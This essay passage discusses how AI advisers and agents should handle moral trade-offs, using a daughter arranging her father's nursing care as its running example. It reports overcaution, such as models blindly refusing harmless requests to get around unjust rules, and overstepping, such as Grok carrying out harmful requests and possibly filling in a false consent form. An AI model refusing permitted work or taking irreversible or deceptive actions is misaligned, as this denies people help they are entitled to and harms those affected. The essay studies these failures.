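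The comparison would have to establish whether the adviser chooses correctly more often than the people who follow it. In the figures used earlier for Enoch's argument, the daughter would choose correctly 60% of the time alone and her adviser 85% of the time. If everyone in her position has equally good judgement, but half follow the adviser's verdict whatever it is and the rest decide for themselves, 72.5% of them choose correctly. If the adviser's verdicts are no better than a coin toss, as ChatGPT's on the trolley problem seemed to be, only 55% choose correctly, compared with 60% without the adviser.

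Stating the trade-off, by contrast, has to work by improving people's own judgement. It would do better than the reliable adviser only if it raised their accuracy from 60% to more than 72.5%, but it would do better than the unreliable adviser even if their accuracy stayed at 60%. The case for stating the trade-off is therefore strongest when nobody knows how good the adviser is, as is usually true when someone asks a chatbot about her father.

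To test how AI advice changes moral judgements, researchers could randomly give people a bare verdict, a verdict with reasons, a balanced statement without a recommendation, or no advice. Counting correct answers would be difficult because the cases with agreed answers are seldom the hard ones. The researchers could instead record people's priorities beforehand, then give some of them verdicts that go against those priorities and see who notices the conflict. They could also ask people to explain their choice to whoever loses by it, and ask some months later whether they would still make it.

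## When an AI system should decide, ask or raise a concern

If a chatbot gives the daughter bad advice, she can still decide not to follow it. Suppose she instead uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. She gives it access to her email and bank account and asks it to arrange her father's care. If the agent misjudges how much her promise matters, it may sign a contract before she finds out.

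An adviser who says "Move him" at least makes the verdict visible, but an agent can settle a trade-off by booking one thing rather than another, perhaps with nobody watching. Delay is also a bigger problem for an agent, because someone else may take the room while it waits for an answer, and people use agents largely to save time.

The third difference is that one policy governs a very large number of cases. If two human advisers are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only 9% of the time, so a second opinion is worth having. If the daughter runs the same model twice and it repeats its mistakes, both answers will be wrong 30% of the time. Every family with similar values will get the same mistake. This may partly explain why Park's participants were more likely to refuse to let an AI adviser act for them than to refuse to consult one.

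### What developers tell their models

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in the Model Spec. The latest revision listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, dated 18 August 2026, clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about their own limits. OpenAI set out its approach to moral opinions in February 2025, writing in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral* quotes that month's version, which gives an assistant's goal as "to assist humanity, not to shape it". ChatGPT would still call fundamental human rights violations such as genocide and slavery wrong.

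So the model should help the user decide contested questions like the daughter's, but it shouldn't pretend that slavery has two respectable sides. Many questions fall somewhere in between, such as whether she may tell her father that he is only going for a fortnight.

A company can adopt this policy without doubting that moral questions have right answers. A priest who tells the daughter to move her father influences one family, and she can ask another priest. A model that told everyone the same thing could shift what a whole society thinks about promises to parents. A widely used system therefore has a reason to hold back its opinion even when the opinion is correct. That reason is weaker when a user has heard both sides and asks the model directly what it thinks.

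OpenAI also limited how often its models should raise moral concerns nobody has asked about. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* reported that a user could get help starting a tobacco company without unprompted ethical questions, but could not get help forging a doctor's signature. The limit is reasonable if the point of raising a concern is to tell people something they may have missed, since anyone founding a tobacco company knows that smoking kills. But suppose the founder asks an agent to choose between two flavours, and the sales data show that one appeals mainly to teenagers. The founder may not have noticed that, so the agent should mention it before ordering the stock.

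In its rules for agents, dated 12 September 2025, OpenAI compares an agent to a consultant with an agreed scope of work, who may take only the actions, pursue only the subgoals and incur only the costs that the client has explicitly or implicitly accepted. The agent should prefer reversible steps, and minimise and disclose irreversible ones. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's top-level rules come first, followed by system messages, instructions from the product's developer and then instructions from the user.

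These principles favour raising a concern before starting. If an agent gives notice to the father's home carers and then has doubts about nursing homes, stopping may leave him with no care, which is worse than finishing the task or never starting it. An agent that finds a serious problem halfway through should therefore look for a safe place to stop, which sometimes means completing the step it is on.

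Anthropic's equivalent document, a constitution for its model Claude, sets standards of honesty "substantially higher" than those people usually expect of each other, according to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*. Many loving relatives would tell a confused man that they were "just going to look at the place". A model that followed the constitution would presumably decline to write that message. This comes close to ranking honesty strictly above kindness, with the usual drawback of such rankings. Scale is again a defence, because if a model lied whenever a lie seemed kind, nobody could rely on its answers, including people it had never lied to.

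In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2026) describes Anthropic's method as based on open-ended moral reasoning and OpenAI's as more "juridical". He recalls asking both companies' systems to find people who had sought advice online about getting around unjust or absurd rules. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, refused. Claude was also reluctant, but it explained why and went ahead once he had answered its concerns. This is one researcher's anecdote, but it illustrates the difference between raising a concern, which the user can answer, and refusing.

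Neither document is evidence of how models behave. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call OpenAI's document a "north star" and say the company is still bringing its systems closer to it.

### Who refuses and who complies

Philosophy Bench, a test by Benedict Brady from 2026, puts models from four companies through 100 everyday scenarios in which a duty conflicts with a good outcome. In one, a vice-president of sales demands confidential customer data before a deadline. In another, a doctor wants to bypass the protocol to get a child into a cancer study. Three AI models judge by majority vote whether each response leans towards duties or towards outcomes. The Decoder reports these differences:

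| Models | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude, from version 4.5 on | The most duty-based. Opus 4.7 complied with 24% of requests that would break a duty |
| Grok 4.2 | The most outcome-based. It carried out requests that other models refused, with little moral reflection |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Changed its approach most when told to favour duties or outcomes, and refused more after either instruction |
| GPT-5 family | The fewest outright mistakes (12.8%), with little moral language and heavy reliance on what the user wanted |

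The differences are large enough to matter to anyone choosing an agent, and most users don't know about them. But the results don't show which model behaves best. Refusing to hand over customer data is probably right, but refusing to help the doctor is more debatable if the child has no other treatment. A compliance rate also doesn't distinguish a flat refusal from an objection with a better suggestion.

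The judges are another weakness. They were Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so of the four companies, only xAI, which makes Grok, had no model on the panel. A majority vote corrects mistakes the judges make independently, but not assumptions they picked up from similar training.

Some tests of workplace decisions give models even less room to raise a concern. *Leading models take chilling tradeoffs* describes an October 2025 preprint in which researchers gave each model 2,440 role-play scenarios, such as deciding whether an agricultural company should adopt a new harvesting protocol. They report that leading models struggled, but each scenario offered only two choices, and a good employee might have refused both until she had spoken to her manager.

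Lazar and two colleagues tested refusals more directly. They collected real cases from online forums in which people wanted help getting around a rule, and used them to generate more. In the main cases, helping would have harmed nobody, and either the rule was unjust, illegitimate or absurd, or an exception was justified. In the control cases, a model would be right to refuse. The GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both sets of cases. Grok helped in both, including with many obviously harmful requests. Claude and Gemini did noticeably better, though every model sided with rules too readily.

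If a model refuses to help people get around a rule equally often whether or not the rule deserves to be obeyed, which Lazar calls "blind refusal", the user can't learn anything about the rule from the refusal. Suppose a nursing home bans visits after six, and a resident's daughter who works until six asks for help persuading the night staff to let her in. A model that treats her request only as an attempt to evade a rule will refuse, while one that weighs the case will ask what the rule is for and may help her write to the manager.

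Lazar blames the GPT results on the Model Spec, which he thinks trains models to defer to any authority. That is plausible, but his comparison doesn't separate the document's effect from other differences between the companies. He discloses funding from OpenAI, which if anything makes his criticism of the company more credible. He also spent six months as a visitor at Google DeepMind, so although he says he hadn't expected the favourable result for Gemini, someone else should test it again.

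### Good reasoning and good conduct

On other points Lazar is more optimistic than most of the research on models' verdicts and reasoning. He thinks leading models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. His group narrowed more than 4,000 generated cases to 1,000 and asked models to list the morally relevant facts in each. When the group placed the same facts among irrelevant details or in long chat transcripts, the models still picked out mostly the same ones.

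He also disputes the low scores on MoReBench, because nobody had measured how well people did on the task the models received. When his group instead asked the models to write marking criteria, as the human experts had done, the models scored as high as 89%. This is a good reason not to read 60% as a failing grade, but it doesn't show that a model will think of those criteria when a user asks for something else, which an agent has to do.

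Lazar accepts most of that. He distinguishes recognising and understanding reasons from being disposed to act on them, and says his group has mainly tested the former. He also thinks the hardest part is coherence across many cases. To measure it, his group wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, where each rung has more of some feature that should make it more worth choosing than the one below. The models compared every rung with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose higher rungs more often. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, while a base model, which had not yet been trained to be an assistant, scored 10%.

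An adviser that lapses in this way gives one odd answer, but an agent that manages care for thousands of people might arrange night cover for a man who fell once last month and not for one who fell three times. Each decision could come with a sensible explanation, and nobody who saw only one of them would notice the problem. However, the ladders used fairly arbitrary statements, and Lazar doesn't claim that they predict real choices.

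### Passing hard choices to people

In *Human in the Loop!*, a 2024 book chapter discussed in Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), Chang argues that current technology "makes no room for hard choices". Designers have ways of handling uncertainty, but she considers hard choices a different phenomenon that needs a new approach to design, with a person in the loop. On her theory of parity, that person does more than check for errors, because an agent that chose for the daughter would take away the daughter's chance to commit herself to one of the options.

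The proposal requires the agent to recognise when options are on a par. In a paper first released in April 2025 and revised for a 2026 conference, Wang argues that agents built to optimise can't do this. He uses the broader term "incommensurable" for options that can't be ranked.

1. An agent built to optimise handles several objectives in one of two ways. It can give each objective a weight and add up the scores, or it can list every option that can't be improved in one respect without a loss in another.
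2. Adding up weighted scores always makes one option better or the two equal, so it leaves no room for incommensurability.
3. The list can't single out incommensurable options either. It would include both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, because each has something the other lacks, and nobody finds that choice hard. It would also include options that are equally good.
4. Therefore neither method can identify a hard choice.

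Planners in self-driving cars combine safety, comfort and progress into a single number, using weights that engineers adjust in tests. Bertsimas and colleagues took a better approach to liver allocation. They simulated hundreds of ways to balance deaths, distance and fairness between regions, discarded those that were worse than another in some respect and better in none, and let policymakers choose among the rest.

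The argument is sound for systems of this type, but it applies much less clearly to agents built on language models, which are the ones the daughter would probably use. Wang concedes that such a model doesn't optimise over real options. He says it plays the role of a decision-maker by predicting text, and he doubts that it could learn to label hard choices reliably, because few of the people who provide training data can tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. But the daughter only needs an agent that stops at the right moments, even if it doesn't grasp the theory of incommensurability, and researchers can test whether it does stop then.

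As a remedy for optimisers, Wang sketches an agent that contains several scoring models with slightly different weights and treats a choice as hard when their results conflict. For example, one model might give the daughter's promise a weight of 0.30 and another 0.45, the two ends of the range used earlier.

| Options | Model with weight 0.30 | Model with weight 0.45 | Agent's response |
|---|---|---|---|
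| Ordinary home care or nursing home | Nursing home | Home | Ask her |
| Home with stairlift and alarm, or nursing home | Nursing home | Home | Ask her |
| Home with night carer, or nursing home | Home | Home | Keep him at home |

The method passes the small-improvement test, but someone has to choose the weights. If the lower weight were 0.38, both models would rank home first from the start and the agent would never ask. The method also treats some ties as hard choices. If one nursing home is nearer and another has a nicer garden, the daughter may be exactly indifferent, yet models with different weights will rank the two differently and the agent will bother her about it.

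Disagreement between the models also can't show whether no weight is correct or the agent just doesn't know the correct one. Wang says his method assumes that no weight is correct, but the scores would be the same either way. This matters less than he suggests for deciding whether to ask, since in both cases the daughter can supply something the agent lacks. It matters more after she answers. If the agent just didn't know her weights, it could learn them from her answer and ask less in future. If the options were on a par, her answer may be a commitment she made on the spot, or just an arbitrary pick, and Wang rightly warns that a system trained on such choices can wrongly treat them as settled preferences.

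### Why the agent can't settle it

Once an agent has identified a hard choice, it can defer to a person, pick at random or try to resolve the choice itself. For Wang, resolving it means coming to prefer one option through deliberation, as Sartre's student might by deciding what kind of man to be. An agent would have to revise its own objectives to do this. Wang says that no known technology gives agents the autonomy to do so as people do, because even systems that adjust their goals follow learning rules that people designed for human purposes.

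One could object that people didn't choose the upbringing that shapes how they revise their goals either. Wang answers that no higher authority usually directs people's revisions. This is a real difference, but perhaps only one of degree. His other reason for caution is stronger. An agent free to change its objectives could change them in ways its users would never accept, and its decisions would be even harder to explain. Some choices should arguably stay with people even if an agent could make them well. The daughter should arguably decide whether to keep her promise, for example, because she is the one who has to answer for breaking it.

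Picking at random is fine for small matters, such as choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but insulting for large ones. Deferring to a human suits large matters better, but Wang thinks Chang relies on it too much. A self-driving car can't return control to the driver whenever it must divide risk between a cyclist and a pedestrian. Lazar similarly says that routine human review of agents in general would lose the benefits people build them for.

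### When asking stops working

People may also approve requests without reading them, and then asking protects nobody. Suppose the agent sends the daughter 40 questions a week, of which 4 matter, and she has time to read 10 properly and approves the rest unread. If she can't tell in advance which ones matter, she will read on average 1 of those 4. A more selective agent might send 8 questions and leave out one that matters. She would read all 8, including the other 3 that matter. So an agent that sometimes misses an important choice can protect her better than one that asks about everything.

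When people approve requests without reading them, the approval itself also does harm. If she taps "yes" on her way to work and the agent cancels her father's carers, the cancellation will be recorded as her choice. The company can point to her consent, and she may blame herself for a decision she never really made.

This counts against asking constantly but not against Chang's proposal, which reserves questions for hard choices. It does mean designers have to treat the user's attention as limited. An agent can save some of it by acting first and telling her afterwards, provided she can undo what it did. If having to undo a wrong step counts as a harm of only 1 on the scale used earlier, the expected harm from acting and telling her is 0.3 when the agent is 70% sure. Acting is then better than asking if the time and worry caused by a question would count for more than 0.3. But this advantage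 is lost if she reads the notice too late to change anything.

### One task, four responses

Suppose the daughter writes to her agent, "I've decided on a nursing home for Dad. Please arrange it." The agent finds two suitable homes that each have a free room. Both require a deposit today, refundable until Friday. Her father's carers have a six-month waiting list, so giving them notice would be hard to undo. She must confirm on either home's admission form that he has agreed to move, and her emails show that nobody has told him.

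| Step | Response |
|---|---|
| Rule out homes that are dearer, further away and no better in any respect | Act |
| Reserve one of the two rooms until Friday | State the conflict and act |
| Give notice to the carers | Ask |
| Confirm on the form that her father has agreed | Decline |

The agent needn't ask about the homes it rules out, because no weighting of her values would favour them. It should reserve a room without waiting for her reply, since she can cancel and might lose both rooms if she is slow to answer. It should tell her what trade-off it made, for example that the home it picked is nearer but her father would have to share a room. Unless she asks for its opinion, it needn't remind her of the promise, since she has obviously thought about it.

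Giving notice to the carers is the one decision the AI system should interrupt her to ask about. Her request for a nursing home could be read as permission to end the care at home, but she may not know about the waiting list. If he can't settle and wants to come back, he may have no carers for months.

The agent should decline to confirm her father's consent because the statement would be false and would deceive the home about the person with the most at stake. Going by the Philosophy Bench results, Claude would probably refuse and Grok might well fill in the form. Refusing alone would be of little use to her, but the agent can also explain the problem, offer to help her prepare for the conversation with her father, and find out what the home requires if he can no longer decide for himself. It should read the form before doing anything else, because if it reached the consent question only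 after the carers had gone, declining would leave him with nobody to look after him.
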